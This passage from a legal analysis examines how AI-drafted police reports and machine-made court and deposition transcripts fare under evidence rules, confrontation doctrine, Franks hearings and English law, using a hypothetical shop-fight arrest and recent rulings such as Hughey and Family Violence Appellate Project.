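The other two conditions are harder to meet. Officers who have forgotten an event usually testify that they routinely write down what they see and would not have signed anything false. That is persuasive when the officer wrote the report herself, because her memory is the most likely source of what it says. The inference fails for an AI draft. The software had attributed the "Yeah" to the man, so the sentence about the admission would have appeared on her screen whether or not she heard him say anything, and her signature shows only that she noticed nothing wrong with it.

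A careful judge should therefore want more evidence, such as a log showing that she replayed the exchange or a recording of her saying, "OK, he's admitting it." If the judge allows the sentence, a lawyer reads it aloud, and the jurors get the written report only if the defense offers it. A remark that the microphone caught but she didn't hear fails the rule because she never knew of it, so the prosecutor would have to play the recording.

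### Offering the report itself

Rule 803(8) lets parties introduce many public records without calling the official who made them. In criminal cases, though, it excludes matters that police officers observed, so the prosecution cannot use a report in place of the officer's testimony. In *United States v. Oates* (1977), the federal appeals court in New York held that prosecutors could not avoid that bar by offering a government chemist's report as a business record. Some courts make exceptions for routine entries, such as a list of license plates crossing a border, and many let a defendant use a police report against the government.

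The bar does not apply in civil cases, where an insurer might offer a crash report or a plaintiff might offer an arrest report against the city. The clerk's words inside the report are still hearsay and need their own exception. The other side can also object that the circumstances make the report untrustworthy, and proof that nobody checked the draft against the footage would support that objection. A dispute over admitting a whole AI-drafted report is probably most likely in a civil suit.

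### Contradictions

If the officer's testimony differs from her report, the defense can confront her with the difference. Under Rule 613, she must normally get a chance to explain the difference before the defense introduces the report to prove it. In federal court, jurors may generally use an unsworn report only to judge her credibility. Some states, including California, also let jurors treat the earlier statement as true.

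Omissions are often more useful than contradictions. Suppose the officer testifies that the man in gray had his fists up, but her report doesn't mention fists. If she wrote the report herself, the lawyer can suggest that she made the detail up later. With an AI draft, she can explain that the software left it out because nobody said "fists" aloud. The lawyer can answer that she had the chance to add it before certifying that the report matched her recollection.

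The first draft is different, because a lawyer can use an earlier statement to contradict a witness only if she made or adopted it. If the draft contains "I think" and the officer's signed report doesn't, the draft shows what she read and what she removed. The defense can question her about the removal, but California's statute forbids treating the software's words as hers.

### Affidavits and *Franks v. Delaware*

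An officer who wants a warrant swears to an affidavit, and many affidavits copy or attach the report. Suppose the officer asked for a warrant to search the man's phone for messages about the fight, and her affidavit included the admission.

Under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a defendant can get a hearing if he makes a substantial preliminary showing that the officer included a false statement in the warrant affidavit knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, and that the warrant depended on it. If he proves this at the hearing, the judge strikes the statement. If the rest of the affidavit doesn't establish probable cause, the judge voids the warrant and excludes the evidence from the search.

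The footage may show that another man said "Yeah," which would prove the statement false, but recklessness is much harder to prove. Lower courts generally ask whether the officer seriously doubted the statement or had obvious reasons to, and *Franks* excludes negligence and innocent mistakes. An officer who skimmed a draft was careless, so the defense needs more, such as a log showing that she never opened the video although department policy required it, or evidence that she had recently corrected the same kind of mistake. Even then, the warrant would probably survive because the clerk's pointing would support probable cause without the admission.

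A prosecutor might also draw a weak comparison between the software and a private informant, whose lies *Franks* does not reach if the officer believed them. An officer who relies on an informant normally tells the judge, who can then weigh the source. But if an affidavit presents the software's inference as the officer's own observation, the judge does not know the source, and many courts apply *Franks* to misleading omissions too.

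Evidence about the department could matter more than evidence about one officer. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), police arrested a man on a warrant that a neighboring county had withdrawn without updating its computer records. The Supreme Court allowed the drugs they found into evidence because the mistake was isolated and negligent, but said exclusion could be justified where errors are systemic or police are reckless in maintaining their records. A court would have more reason to exclude evidence if a department knew its AI drafts often misattributed speech and turned off the safeguards anyway.

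### Statements in England and Wales

Under section 9 of the Criminal Justice Act 1967, a signed written statement is evidence to the same extent as live testimony if it carries a declaration of truth, the other side has received a copy, and nobody objects in time. Lawyers usually read it aloud in court. A defense lawyer who receives a statement drafted by a tool such as Hertfordshire's ADA therefore has a short time to insist on questioning the witness. She should compare the statement with the recorded interview in that time, because the tool's wording may otherwise become the witness's evidence. The court can also decide on its own initiative to require the witness to attend.

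Under section 139 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, witnesses who attend trial may refresh their memory from a document they "made or verified" earlier. They must testify that it records what they recollected at that time, which is harder to say honestly if AI wrote the full draft.

The same act addresses machine statements more directly than the American rules do. Under section 129, if the accuracy of a machine statement depends on information a person supplied, a party cannot use the statement to prove a fact without proving that the information was accurate. An English prosecutor could not avoid calling the witness by offering ADA's first draft as the output of a reliable system, because the draft's accuracy depends on what the witness said.

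### Whose words are they?

Police agencies hold that the officer who signs a report is its author. ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026) quotes Raul Garcia, who represents Arizona's state police, as saying that under the agency's policy the trooper "remains the author of the report" and is responsible for its accuracy. The law has long let people adopt words they didn't write. They sign affidavits that lawyers drafted and statements that detectives wrote, and cross-examiners hold them to the wording.

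The opposing argument is that nobody can question the source of part of the account. The officer can explain why she didn't change the sentence about the admission, but not why the software attributed the "Yeah" to the man in gray. Stanley ties this to defendants' right to confront their accusers, which in his view requires that they be able to find out how the evidence against them was produced.

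Ferguson contrasts two views of the police report. The narrow one treats it as a way to pass facts along, so it matters little who wrote it if it is true. The broader one treats writing it as a safeguard that holds officers to account, because an officer who has to put her grounds for a search into words may notice that she has none.

Mary Fan points out in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, that officers pasted boilerplate into reports long before language models, changing the names and dates. This is an obvious objection to Ferguson's case for the importance of authorship, but she still finds the case compelling. Boilerplate is easier to recognize than AI-written text, because a lawyer who has read ten drunk-driving reports knows the stock paragraphs, while a language model writes new sentences about the defendant that look like something the officer observed.

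Only the officer can supply some parts of a report, above all her reasons for using force. In the Associated Press article *Judge warns of AI-written immigration use-of-force reports* (2025), Ian Adams said that courts need "the specific thoughts of that specific officer." If the draft says she was afraid and she did not supply that statement, her signature is a poor substitute for her own account.

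### The Confrontation Clause cases

In *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), prosecutors played jurors a recorded statement that the defendant's wife had given to police about a stabbing. She did not testify. The Supreme Court held that the Confrontation Clause bars the prosecution from using a "testimonial" statement, roughly one made to help build a criminal case, unless the speaker testifies, or is unavailable and the defendant has already had a chance to cross-examine her. The Court added that the clause places no limit on earlier statements by someone who does testify. The clause therefore usually doesn't bar a signed police report, because the officer who signed it testifies.

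The officer's testimony satisfies the Confrontation Clause even if she has forgotten the event. In *United States v. Owens* (1988), a prison counselor who had survived a severe beating remembered identifying his attacker from a hospital bed but could not remember seeing him. The Court held that the chance to question the counselor was enough. An officer who remembers neither the admission nor approving the sentence that reports it gives the defense much less to question her about than the counselor did.

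The next three cases, all about laboratory reports, matter when the signing officer is unavailable. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the Supreme Court held that sworn certificates identifying a powder as cocaine were testimonial, so the analysts had to testify. In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), the analyst who had certified a drunk-driving suspect's blood test was on unpaid leave, and the state had a colleague testify instead. New Mexico's courts had reasoned that the absent analyst merely copied a number from a machine, but the Supreme Court disagreed because the analyst had also certified that he received the sample intact and followed the procedure. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), a substitute expert based his opinion on an absent analyst's notes. The Court held that when an expert repeats an absent analyst's statements to support an opinion, and they support it only if true,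 the prosecution is using them for their truth. It left the state court to decide whether the notes were testimonial.

If the officer from the shop has left the force and will not testify, the sergeant who approved her report cannot take her place. An Axon engineer cannot either, because the engineer could describe the software but was not at the shop. Under *Bullcoming*, the prosecutor also cannot excuse her absence by arguing that she merely passed along what the recording contained, because by signing the report she certified that she had reviewed the account and that it matched her recollection.

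Courts hold that purely machine-generated output is not hearsay, because Rule 801 defines a statement as something a *person* asserts. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the federal appeals court for the western states considered a Google Earth image showing where agents had arrested a man near the Mexican border. It held that the marker and coordinates on the image were not hearsay because the program had placed them automatically. A marker placed and labeled by a person would have been hearsay. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), where the developer of a DNA-analysis program had testified, New York's highest court likewise held that the program's source code was not a declarant.

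An AI-drafted police report mixes human statements with a program's inferences. The man gave the answer, the program inferred that he was the speaker, and the officer certified the report by signing it. The signed sentence is the officer's, but a prosecutor who offered the transcript or the first draft could try to call that document machine output.

In *Machine Testimony* (2017), the law professor Andrea Roth argues that some machines do make claims, and that these claims may be wrong because of the machine's design, its inputs or a malfunction. Cross-examination cannot expose those faults, so she proposes other tests, such as letting the defense examine the machine before trial and show the jury its inconsistent outputs. She also argues that a machine's output should sometimes count as the testimony of a witness under the Confrontation Clause, a position courts have not adopted. Her proposed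 tests suit drafting software well, since an expert could change who speaks first on a test recording and see whether the software then attributes the admission to the other man.

### Testing both views on the forgotten sentence

The practical difference between the two views depends on whether the officer testifies and whether the recording survives.

| Situation | If the sentence is the officer's | If it is the machine's |
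|---|---|---|
| Officer testifies, recording survives | Jurors hear the clip, and the defense asks why she signed | Jurors hear the clip and can ignore the speaker label |
| Officer testifies, recording lost | The prosecutor must show that she once knew of the admission | No hearsay bar, but the prosecutor must defend the software's reliability |
| Officer absent, recording survives | The report stays out; another witness may be able to authenticate the clip | The same clip comes in |
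| Officer absent, recording lost | The report stays out under *Crawford* | The transcript might come in, with nobody to question about it |

Whether a court treats the officer or the software as the report's author may decide the case when both the officer and the recording are unavailable, but it hardly matters when the recording survives. Arguing that the software is the author is risky for the defense in an American court, because success would remove the hearsay and confrontation objections. The defense could then object only to the report's reliability, under rules that do not clearly cover machine output offered without an expert. Rule 707, which was proposed to fill that gap, has stalled.

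The safer course is to argue that the sentence is the officer's and that she cannot show she ever knew it to be true. Evidence about how the software works supports that argument.

### A cross-examination in order

At trial, the officer has testified that the man in gray admitted pushing the other man. On cross-examination, the defendant's lawyer asks short questions that suggest their own answers. She has watched the whole recording and has a document ready in case the officer disagrees. If the clip clearly shows her client saying "Yeah," she should not challenge the admission, because the prosecutor will play the clip.

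**Whether software was used.** The lawyer begins by asking, "Software wrote the first version of this report, didn't it?" According to Axon, an audit trail or log can show when an officer used Draft One, by user or by report, so the officer has little reason to deny it. If the department uses public chatbots, there may be no log, and the lawyer should ask at a pretrial hearing instead of risking a surprise in front of the jury.

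The prosecutor may object that the drafting tool is irrelevant, like a spell checker. Judges can limit repetitive or confusing questions, but the defense may fairly ask how a witness came to certify the disputed sentence. The prosecutor would do better to raise the software first, during her own questions, so that it doesn't surprise the jury later.

Before playing any footage, the lawyer questions the officer about what she recalled before reading the draft: "You hadn't written down anything about an admission before you read the software's version. You have no notes from that night. And today, apart from this report, you don't remember him saying it." If the footage came first, the officer could describe the clip as though she remembered it.

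The prosecutor can reply that the officer read the draft within about an hour of the event, when she remembered it far better than she does now, and would have noticed an invented confession. Jurors may well accept that. The reply is weaker for a one-word answer in a noisy shop than for a detailed confession, and the defense can call an expert to explain that reading an account can alter a memory.

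Suppose the department saved the AI draft, and it shows that the officer changed 60 of its 420 words. The lawyer can point out that she edited other sentences but left the one containing "admitted" unchanged, and that the man never used that word. Style is an uncertain clue to authorship, and it may become less reliable because Axon has described a feature that would teach Draft One an agency's style and formatting preferences from past use.

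Resch passes on questions that Ferguson suggests asking the officer: what source material she consulted, how long she spent comparing the draft with the recording, and what discrepancies she found. In the invented log for this arrest, the draft appeared at 9:42 and she signed at 9:58. The recording lasts 23 minutes, so she could not have played all of it at normal speed in those 16 minutes.

The prosecutor can reasonably answer that the officer's 60 changes show she read the draft attentively, that she left this sentence alone because she believed it, and that she didn't need to replay 23 minutes she had just lived through. Resch thinks an officer who cannot explain how she checked a report loses her credibility and that the report loses its integrity. That goes too far, since few people could describe how they proofread a document a year earlier.

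**What the recording shows.** The lawyer plays ten seconds of video. In it, the officer asks her question, and a "Yeah" comes from the left of the picture while the man in gray is in front of the camera with his mouth closed. The lawyer then asks, "That wasn't his voice, was it?" If the officer agrees, the lawyer should stop, because another question would invite her to explain.

The prosecutor will call it an honest mistake and point out that the clerk identified the man anyway. If the video doesn't show who spoke, she will tell the jurors to listen and decide for themselves. But she should not argue that the report confirms the video. Stanley observes that an officer's memory is separate evidence from a recording, while an AI summary of the recording only repeats it.

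If the department didn't save the AI draft, the lawyer can ask the officer, "So nobody can show this jury what the software wrote and what you wrote?" The officer will probably answer, correctly, that she doesn't control the settings, so an administrator is a better witness on this point.

The prosecutor can repeat Axon's argument, recorded by EFF, that an officer using a word processor doesn't save every draft either. She can add that the department kept the footage, which is better evidence than any draft. That reply is strong in this case because the video exposes the mistake, but it has little force when the footage is missing. Resch argues that missing drafts and logs should create a presumption that the report is unreliable, but no court is known to have adopted one.

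### Motions and rulings so far

No court in any country is publicly known to have decided whether a jury may hear an AI-drafted police report, held a *Franks* hearing over one, or ruled on one under the Confrontation Clause. The known decisions concern earlier stages of a case or related documents.

| Court and date | Document | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maricopa County, Arizona, 2026 | Trooper's statement of probable cause, drafted with Truleo | No finding of probable cause; suspect released |
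| Maricopa County, Arizona, November 2026 | Gilbert arrest narrative, drafted with Draft One | Felony rejected on the facts; misdemeanors stood |
| Federal court, Chicago, November 2025 | Immigration agent's use-of-force report, drafted with ChatGPT | Footnote on credibility in a civil case |
| Court of Appeal, England, September 2026 | Victim's statement, drafted with Copilot (*R v Gibson*) | Police conduct condemned; ground of appeal rejected |
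| Federal court, Michigan, June 2026 | AI transcript of a police interview (*United States v. Smith*) | Motion to suppress denied |

The Arizona drunk-driving decision comes closest to a ruling on authorship. Police accused the driver of going about 100 miles an hour in Phoenix. According to ABC News, the trooper reported a smell of alcohol, several open containers and "six out of six" signs of intoxication in sobriety tests. *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (Henderson, 2026) gives the trooper's full disclosure, which attributed every fact solely to the officer's account. Commissioner Daniel Fenzel wrote that he was still "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether a generative AI had authored the allegations.

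If the trooper observed those things, there was ample probable cause. A magistrate may rely on hearsay at this stage, and an officer vouching for the facts is normally enough. Fenzel's caution is still understandable. He had only documents to go on, and the standard eye test for drunkenness has six signs, so a language model could produce "six out of six" from its training on such reports. Nothing suggests that it did, and a few minutes of testimony from the trooper could have settled the question.

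Fenzel said that the case could still go forward despite the ruling. The Supreme Court held in *Gerstein v. Pugh* (1975) that an illegal detention does not void a later conviction. Henderson reports that the suspect then missed his November 12 court date.

Fenzel's second decision shows that AI drafting was not enough on its own to defeat a charge. The felony in the Gilbert domestic-violence case required that the alleged victim reasonably feared imminent injury, but Focal News reports that the narrative described no specific threats and no movement toward that person. The felony would probably have failed even if the officer had written the report by hand, and the misdemeanors survived despite Fenzel's doubts about the software's contribution.

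Both officers had disclosed their use of AI. An officer who hadn't disclosed it would have faced no such doubts, so rulings like these may reward concealment in states that don't require disclosure, such as Arizona.

The Chicago footnote's sentence about credibility is conditional, beginning, "To the extent that agents use ChatGPT." The other sentence describes the agent's request to ChatGPT. Above the Law's *ICE Using ChatGPT To Write Use-Of-Force Reports, As Fascism Meets Laziness*, a hostile commentary, reproduces both. The judge did not find that the software had caused any particular error. Ellis (2025), in *Opinion and Order*, rejected the agents' accounts mainly by comparing them with video. One agent had written that protesters were becoming more hostile, but the footage showed them simply standing there. Agents also reported that a cyclist had thrown a bicycle at them, when they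 had taken a protester's bicycle and thrown it aside. A federal appeals court had put the injunction on hold the day before the opinion, finding it too broad.

In the Michigan case, the mistake seemed to favor the defendant. eDiscovery Today (2026) reports that an AI-generated transcript made it look as though he had asked for a lawyer during a police interview, which would normally have required the detectives to stop questioning him. Judge Terrence Berg treated the apparent request as a transcription error and refused to suppress the evidence. A transcript can mislead lawyers for either side if they haven't checked it against the recording.

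Some challenges have not yet produced a known ruling. In Palm Beach County, Florida, the defense lawyers Scott Skier and Nellie King are attacking officers' credibility on the ground that no records separate the software's words from the officer's, according to Criminal Legal News. Trial judges often rule on such arguments aloud without publishing a decision, so there may be other rulings that nobody outside the courtroom has noticed.

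### Why guilty pleas hide the question

There are few rulings even though there are many AI-drafted reports. According to Stanley, Axon's executives were saying by late 2024 that most agencies using Draft One used it for all incidents, including felonies and arrests.

Most of the cases end before anyone tests the report in court. In *Missouri v. Frye* (2012), the Supreme Court noted that guilty pleas account for about 97% of federal convictions and 94% of state ones. A defendant who pleads guilty gives up cross-examination and, under *Tollett v. Henderson* (1973), generally cannot raise earlier constitutional violations. He therefore usually cannot appeal over a false statement in a warrant affidavit, even if his lawyer discovers it after the plea.

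Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure lets a defendant enter a conditional guilty plea and still appeal an earlier ruling against him, such as the denial of a *Franks* motion. The judge and the prosecutor must both agree. A prosecutor with a weak report has little reason to agree, and may offer a better deal to avoid a ruling altogether.

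## Automated transcription of court hearings

Suppose the jury convicts the man in gray and he appeals. The appeals judges weren't at the trial and will normally decide his case from a written transcript. As the Supreme Court of California explains in *Family Violence Appellate Project v. Superior Court* (2026), appeals courts presume that the trial court's judgment is correct, so the appellant has to show a mistake from the record. If the transcript omits his lawyer's objection, the court will usually treat the objection as never made.

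A wrong word can hurt the defendant as much as a missing one. When his lawyer asked the officer, "That wasn't his voice, was it?", she answered, "It wasn't." If the transcript reads "It was," the appeals judges will believe that she stood by her report.

For the jail call, the recording was the evidence and the transcript only helped jurors follow it. But courts usually treat the certified transcript of the trial itself as the official record, and any recording as a source for preparing it.

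### Who certifies the record

A stenographic reporter takes down every word in the courtroom on a shorthand machine. Some reporters, called voice writers, instead repeat everything into a mask that muffles their voice, and software trained on that voice turns it into text. In a courtroom with digital recording, a transcriber types up the hearing later, often only if somebody orders a transcript. Speech recognition software can replace the typing, and a person may or may not correct its draft against the audio.

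Federal courts may record hearings by shorthand, stenotype, stenomask or electronic sound recording, according to U.S. Courts' *Federal Court Reporting Program*. Under 28 USC 753, a transcript is official only if it is made from records that the reporter, or another individual designated to produce the record, has certified. A certified transcript is "prima facie a correct statement" of the testimony, meaning that courts accept it unless someone shows that it is wrong. The clerk must keep the original notes or recordings for at least ten years, and anyone may inspect them free of charge.

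The statute requires an individual to certify an official federal transcript, so software cannot produce one alone. The statute does not prohibit that individual from starting with a machine draft.

A stenographer can honestly certify what she heard in the room, but a transcriber who was somewhere else can certify only that the text matches the recording, and cannot restore an answer the microphones missed. One federal form, reproduced in vLex's *Certificate of Official Court Reporter*, addresses this problem early. It requires a reporter who records an arraignment, plea or sentencing to certify that she has played the recording back and that a person could transcribe it "without undue difficulty."

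### Correcting a mistake

Trial witnesses don't normally review the transcript of their testimony, so the lawyers have to find the errors. In *United States v. Carter* (reproduced by OpenJurist), a defendant argued that a judge violated section 753 by correcting the transcript. The federal appeals court in New York disagreed, because a record that is only prima facie correct must be open to correction.

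Under Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 10(e), the trial judge settles disputes about whether the record matches what happened at trial, even after the appeal has begun. Most states have a similar procedure. If the court recorded the trial of the man in gray, the judge can play the officer's answer and correct the transcript in a few minutes. If the reporter's notes are the only source and they also read "It was," his lawyer has to rely on what people remember of a three-syllable answer from months earlier. An audio backup is therefore worth having even with an excellent stenographer.

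### When there is no record

If the record is missing, Rule 10(c) lets the appellant write a statement of the evidence using the best available means, including memory. The other side can object, and the trial judge settles the final version. This may be enough for a short hearing, but nobody can reconstruct a week of testimony that way.

Federal appeals courts disagree about when a gap in the transcript requires a new trial. Many require the defendant to show how the missing part harmed the appeal. In *United States v. Selva* (1977), the Fifth Circuit did not require that showing when a substantial and significant part of the record was missing and the defendant had a new lawyer on appeal, because a new lawyer cannot know what errors the missing part contained.

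Texas state courts order a new trial if a significant part of the record is lost through no fault of the appellant, is necessary to the appeal, and cannot be replaced by agreement. Human reporters can cause such losses too. In a case before the Texas Court of Appeals (2015), a reporter had repeatedly failed to hand over her audio and stenographic files. The trial judge found that she had violated her oath and that the appellant was entitled to a new trial.

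In *Jameson v. Desta* (2018), the California Supreme Court held that courts must give people who qualify for fee waivers a way to obtain a record of their hearings. A prisoner had sued a prison doctor for malpractice and lost in a trial court that did not supply a reporter. An appeals court then ruled against him because there was no record of the hearing. The Supreme Court reversed, noting that the absence of a record will "frequently be fatal" to an appeal.

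English courts are less willing to overturn convictions because of gaps in the trial record. In *R v Le Caer* (1972), the Court of Appeal held that a missing shorthand note was not in itself a reason to quash a conviction. The appellant had to point to something suggesting that the trial had gone wrong.

### Depositions

A deposition is sworn questioning outside court before trial, mostly in civil cases. Lawyers began using speech recognition for depositions sooner than courts did for hearings, partly because lawyers choose and pay for the method themselves.

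Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 30, the lawyer who calls the deposition may record it by audio, video or stenography. An officer, often the reporter or a notary, swears in the witness and certifies that the deposition accurately records the testimony. If the witness or a party asks before the deposition ends, the witness gets 30 days to review the transcript or recording and list any changes with reasons. A lawyer should always ask for this review when the transcript is machine-made. A party who notices a transcription error must object promptly or lose the objection.

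The leading ruling on software-made transcripts is from Texas. Patrick Hughey sued Reddico Construction for wrongful termination. In January 2025 his lawyer questioned Reddico's representative over Zoom. A company called Skribe.ai turned the video into a transcript using speech-to-text software and a transcriptionist who was not a certified reporter. The witness reviewed the text, corrected it and certified that it was accurate.

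Reddico asked the trial judge to bar the transcript, citing a statute under which a certified shorthand reporter must report "all depositions conducted in this state." It did not claim the transcript contained a mistake. The judge struck the transcript and blocked three more depositions that Hughey planned to record the same way. The Texas Court of Appeals left the order in place in *In Re Patrick Hughey v. the State of Texas* (2025), noting that Hughey could still play the video and had time to hire a certified reporter to transcribe it.

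The Supreme Court of Texas, in *In re Patrick Hughey* (2026), reversed that result on December 4. It held that when a party records a deposition without a stenographer, Texas law neither requires nor forbids any particular way of making the transcript. An opponent can ask the judge to order a new transcript from a certified reporter, but must first show that the method or the text is unreliable, and the use of software is not enough to show this. A lawyer who knowingly or recklessly uses a materially wrong transcript risks severe sanctions.

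ABA Journal's *Texas Supreme Court clears way for AI deposition transcripts* (2026) describes the decision as allowing more AI use by lawyers. The court did not rule on whether Skribe's software is accurate, and the decision covers depositions, not the official record of a trial. Placing the burden on the objector is reasonable when the video survives, because the objector can play it and list the errors. It would be much less fair if the side that made the transcript had lost the video, and a judge should then want more than the vendor's general claims about its software.

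### Courts that use speech recognition

| Place | What the software does | Is there audio to check? | Does the witness review the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence County, Ohio | Drafts a transcript that the reporter corrects and certifies | Yes, the court records every proceeding | Not normally |
| North Dakota | Nothing official as of early 2025, though the state planned for it | Yes, when the court records the hearing | Not normally |
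| Kerala, India | Records witnesses' testimony in trial courts | Unclear | Yes, and the deposition is signed |
| England and Wales | Subject of an accuracy study in the Crown Court | Yes, the Crown Court records its hearings | Not normally |

*Technology Helps Court in Lawrence County Deliver Timely Transcripts*, from Court News Ohio, describes how a court reporter corrects AI drafts at the Common Pleas Court in Lawrence County, Ohio. The reporter, Tina Riedel, attends every hearing to watch the microphones and recording software. When someone orders a transcript, she feeds the audio to a program that drafts an hour of speech in under 15 minutes. She then corrects the draft while listening to the entire recording, and can isolate one microphone to hear a quiet voice. Judge Andrew Ballard said, "Nothing is certified straight from AI."

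Automated transcription is weakest in rapid exchanges, such as a lawyer questioning a witness. Riedel often finds those passages too hard to clean up, so she deletes them and types them from scratch. They are also the part of a trial most likely to matter on appeal. If a court skipped her retyping, its transcript would be least accurate where the lawyer for the man in gray cross-examined the officer.

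North Dakota's plans were more contentious. In January 2025 the state Supreme Court's rulemaking committee voted unanimously to change how court staff prepare transcripts, according to Government Technology's *N.D. State Committee Sets Stage for AI Court Transcriptions* (2025). The state court administrator, Sally Holewa, had proposed recording audio of every proceeding from January 2026 and ending reporters' per-page fees. Courts could later use speech recognition on the recordings, but Holewa said the technology was not yet ready to replace official records. The North Dakota Supreme Court's *Administrative Rule 39* (2023) requires whoever prepares a transcript to certify it, and requires courts to keep audio recordings in their recording software. The North Dakota Court System's *Order 36* (2026), in force since May 18, holds court staff responsible for the accuracy of any record they produce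 with generative AI.

Kerala's High Court directed trial courts to record witness testimony with Adalat AI, a speech-to-text tool, from November 1, 2025. Moneylife's *Kerala Becomes 1st State To Make AI-based Witness Recording Mandatory* (2025) dates the order to September 27. A pilot had started in February 2025 in four trial courts in Ernakulam district, and Onmanorama (2025) reports that one of those courts handles sexual violence against women and children.

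Automated transcription is appealing partly because of the method it replaces. According to Bar and Bench's *Kerala High Court mandates all courts in State to adopt AI tool* (2025), judges used to write the testimony down themselves or dictate it to a typist. The record could therefore be the judge's paraphrase of what the witness said. Software that transcribes the witness directly may produce a record closer to the witness's own words, mistakes included, but if the judge dictates into the software, the record is still the judge's version.

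Kerala also has a safeguard that American trials lack. India's criminal procedure code has the court read the completed testimony back to the witness, in the presence of the defendant or the defense lawyer, and correct it if necessary. Lokmat Times' *Kerala HC goes digital, AI set to transform court processes* adds that staff upload the deposition to the courts' case management system once it is signed. An attentive witness would probably catch a dropped "not," but a tired one may agree to anything that sounds roughly right, and without audio an appeals court could not check what the witness said. The High Court has warned, in guidelines that BOOM quotes, that most AI tools produce erroneous results.

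Courts in England and Wales are still testing automated transcription. In April 2026 the Ministry of Justice announced a study of how accurately Justice Transcribe, a system built by the courts service, transcribes Crown Court hearings. According to the Law Gazette, victims could receive machine-made transcripts free if the study succeeds, instead of paying commercial firms hundreds or even thousands of pounds. The government had already tried AI transcription in its immigration tribunal and called the early findings encouraging, but did not give an error rate. New Law Journal reported that the Law Society, which represents solicitors, asked courts to keep the audio so that people can check the text.

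An appeals court deciding whether a judge misdirected the jury needs a more accurate transcript than a victim who wants to read what the judge said at sentencing, so a system that is accurate enough for victims needs a separate test for appeals. Local Government Lawyer's *HMCTS to pilot AI transcription service for court records* reports that the pilot aims to find out how the software could meet the required accuracy standards while cutting time and cost.

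### How accurate the transcripts are

Courts have published very little data on how accurate speech recognition is in their own courtrooms. North Dakota once ran a pilot that aimed for 93% accuracy, according to Kayla Richards, president of the state's court reporters' association. She said of the software, "They are not even close to being accurate," adding that it did not identify speakers and struggled with heavy accents. Opponents of the state's plan also submitted two transcripts of the same Bismarck hearing from November 2024, one by a certified reporter and one by an outside vendor's software. The comparison is useful, but one hearing chosen by one side cannot establish an error rate.

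Even at 93% accuracy, a 250-word page of testimony would contain about 17 wrong words. The best systems on the public speech-recognition leaderboard now reach about 95.6%, on cleaner audio than many courtrooms provide. That is close to the 95% the National Court Reporters Association requires on the dictation tests for its basic certificate. But the comparison makes the software look better than it should, because a working reporter can stop a mumbling witness, ask two lawyers to speak one at a time, and proofread before certifying.

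Better evidence exists for the older alternative to stenography, in which a person transcribes a recording. In 1983 the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, compared transcripts made from shorthand and from audiotape. It concluded that recording, if properly managed, could provide an accurate record at lower cost. That finding does not show that software can replace the transcriber, and nobody appears to have published a comparable study of speech recognition.

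No publicly known appeal has been decided because of an error in a machine-made transcript of a hearing. *Hughey* concerned who may make a transcript, not whether the transcript in that case was accurate. One reason may be that courts like Lawrence County's have a person correct the draft before it becomes official, which also hides the software's errors from anyone reading the appeal.

### The shortage and the people arguing about it

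The administrators' case is strongest in California, where the law long barred courts from recording most family, probate and larger civil cases, even when no reporter was available. *Shortage of Court Reporters in California*, from California Courts, counts about 4.2 million such hearings between April 2023 and March 2026, of which about 3 million (71%) had no word-for-word record. In Los Angeles, presiding judge Samantha Jessner counted an average of 1,571 hearings a day without such a record in 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). She authorized recording in some cases despite the statute.

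The courts employ 1,101 reporters and say they need another 458. Between January 2023 and March 2026 they hired about 382 and lost about 366. At that pace, filling the gap would take nearly a century, although hiring improved in 2025. Almost half of active licenses are at least 30 years old, and the state issued only 176 new ones in the 2024–25 fiscal year.

Cost is another argument for automated transcription. The median court reporter costs a California court about $205,000 a year in salary and benefits, so 458 more would cost roughly $94 million a year. Litigants who hire their own reporter pay around $3,300 per day of trial, according to a survey of 49 private lawyers. At that rate, a parent in a custody dispute would pay nearly $10,000 for a reporter at a three-day trial, before knowing whether there would be an appeal.

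On August 10, 2026, California's Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Family Violence Appellate Project* that courts must allow electronic recording when it is needed to protect people who cannot afford a court reporter and none is available. According to At the Lectern's *Supreme Court creates exception to statute prohibiting most electronic recording* (2026), the court relied on its common-law powers instead of the constitution and hinted that lawmakers should not try to undo the ruling. CalMatters' *No court reporter?* (2026) called the ruling a blow to reporters' unions. Four days later, Santa Clara County's court dropped its own narrower order on recording to follow the ruling.

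Court reporters say that courts helped create the shortage. KALW's *California Supreme Court rules that courts must allow electronic recordings of hearings* (2026) lists mass layoffs among the causes, along with an aging workforce, hard licensing exams and the profession's low profile. A lawyer told the court that tight budgets amounted to a hiring freeze. Stenographers also fear, reasonably given the cost figures, that administrators will use recording to replace them. They prefer training and licensing more people. Voice writers already make up 48% of California's recent hires, and a bill analyzed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2783* (2026) would let applicants use a national certificate to satisfy part of the state exam.

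Court reporters and administrators both have money at stake. Reporters often earn fees for each page as well as a salary, and California's courts spent $25.2 million on transcripts in 2024–25. In North Dakota, where the fee was $3.25 a page, Holewa opposed an increase that she said would cost state bodies about $45,000 a year. Administrators who want to cut these payments also choose which figures to publish. Companies that sell depositions have interests too, and several filed briefs in *Hughey* alongside the reporters' associations.

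The North Dakota judges who opposed Holewa's plan had less to gain financially, so their objections are more credible. Every judge in three of the state's districts signed letters against it. They worried about errors and about confidential details that reporters normally redact, such as victims' names. They also described a day in November 2024 when servers and recording equipment in Bismarck and Mandan failed for hours, and hearings went ahead because reporters were there. Holewa replied that the state had used digital recording for more than 20 years and that outside transcribers follow strict confidentiality rules.

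The National Court Reporters Association's *Emerging Ethical and Legal Issues Related to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) makes the profession's national case and treats speech recognition, voice cloning and digital recording together. These raise different problems, though, and California's shortage is mainly a reason to record hearings. Most hearings never lead to an appeal, so a court could keep the audio of all 3 million and pay someone to transcribe only those that people need. Speech recognition would make the transcription faster, perhaps by the half that Riedel and Ballard estimate. A court would save more by recording every hearing and leaving the software's text uncorrected, but then the man in gray would have to find out for himself that "It was" should read "It wasn't."
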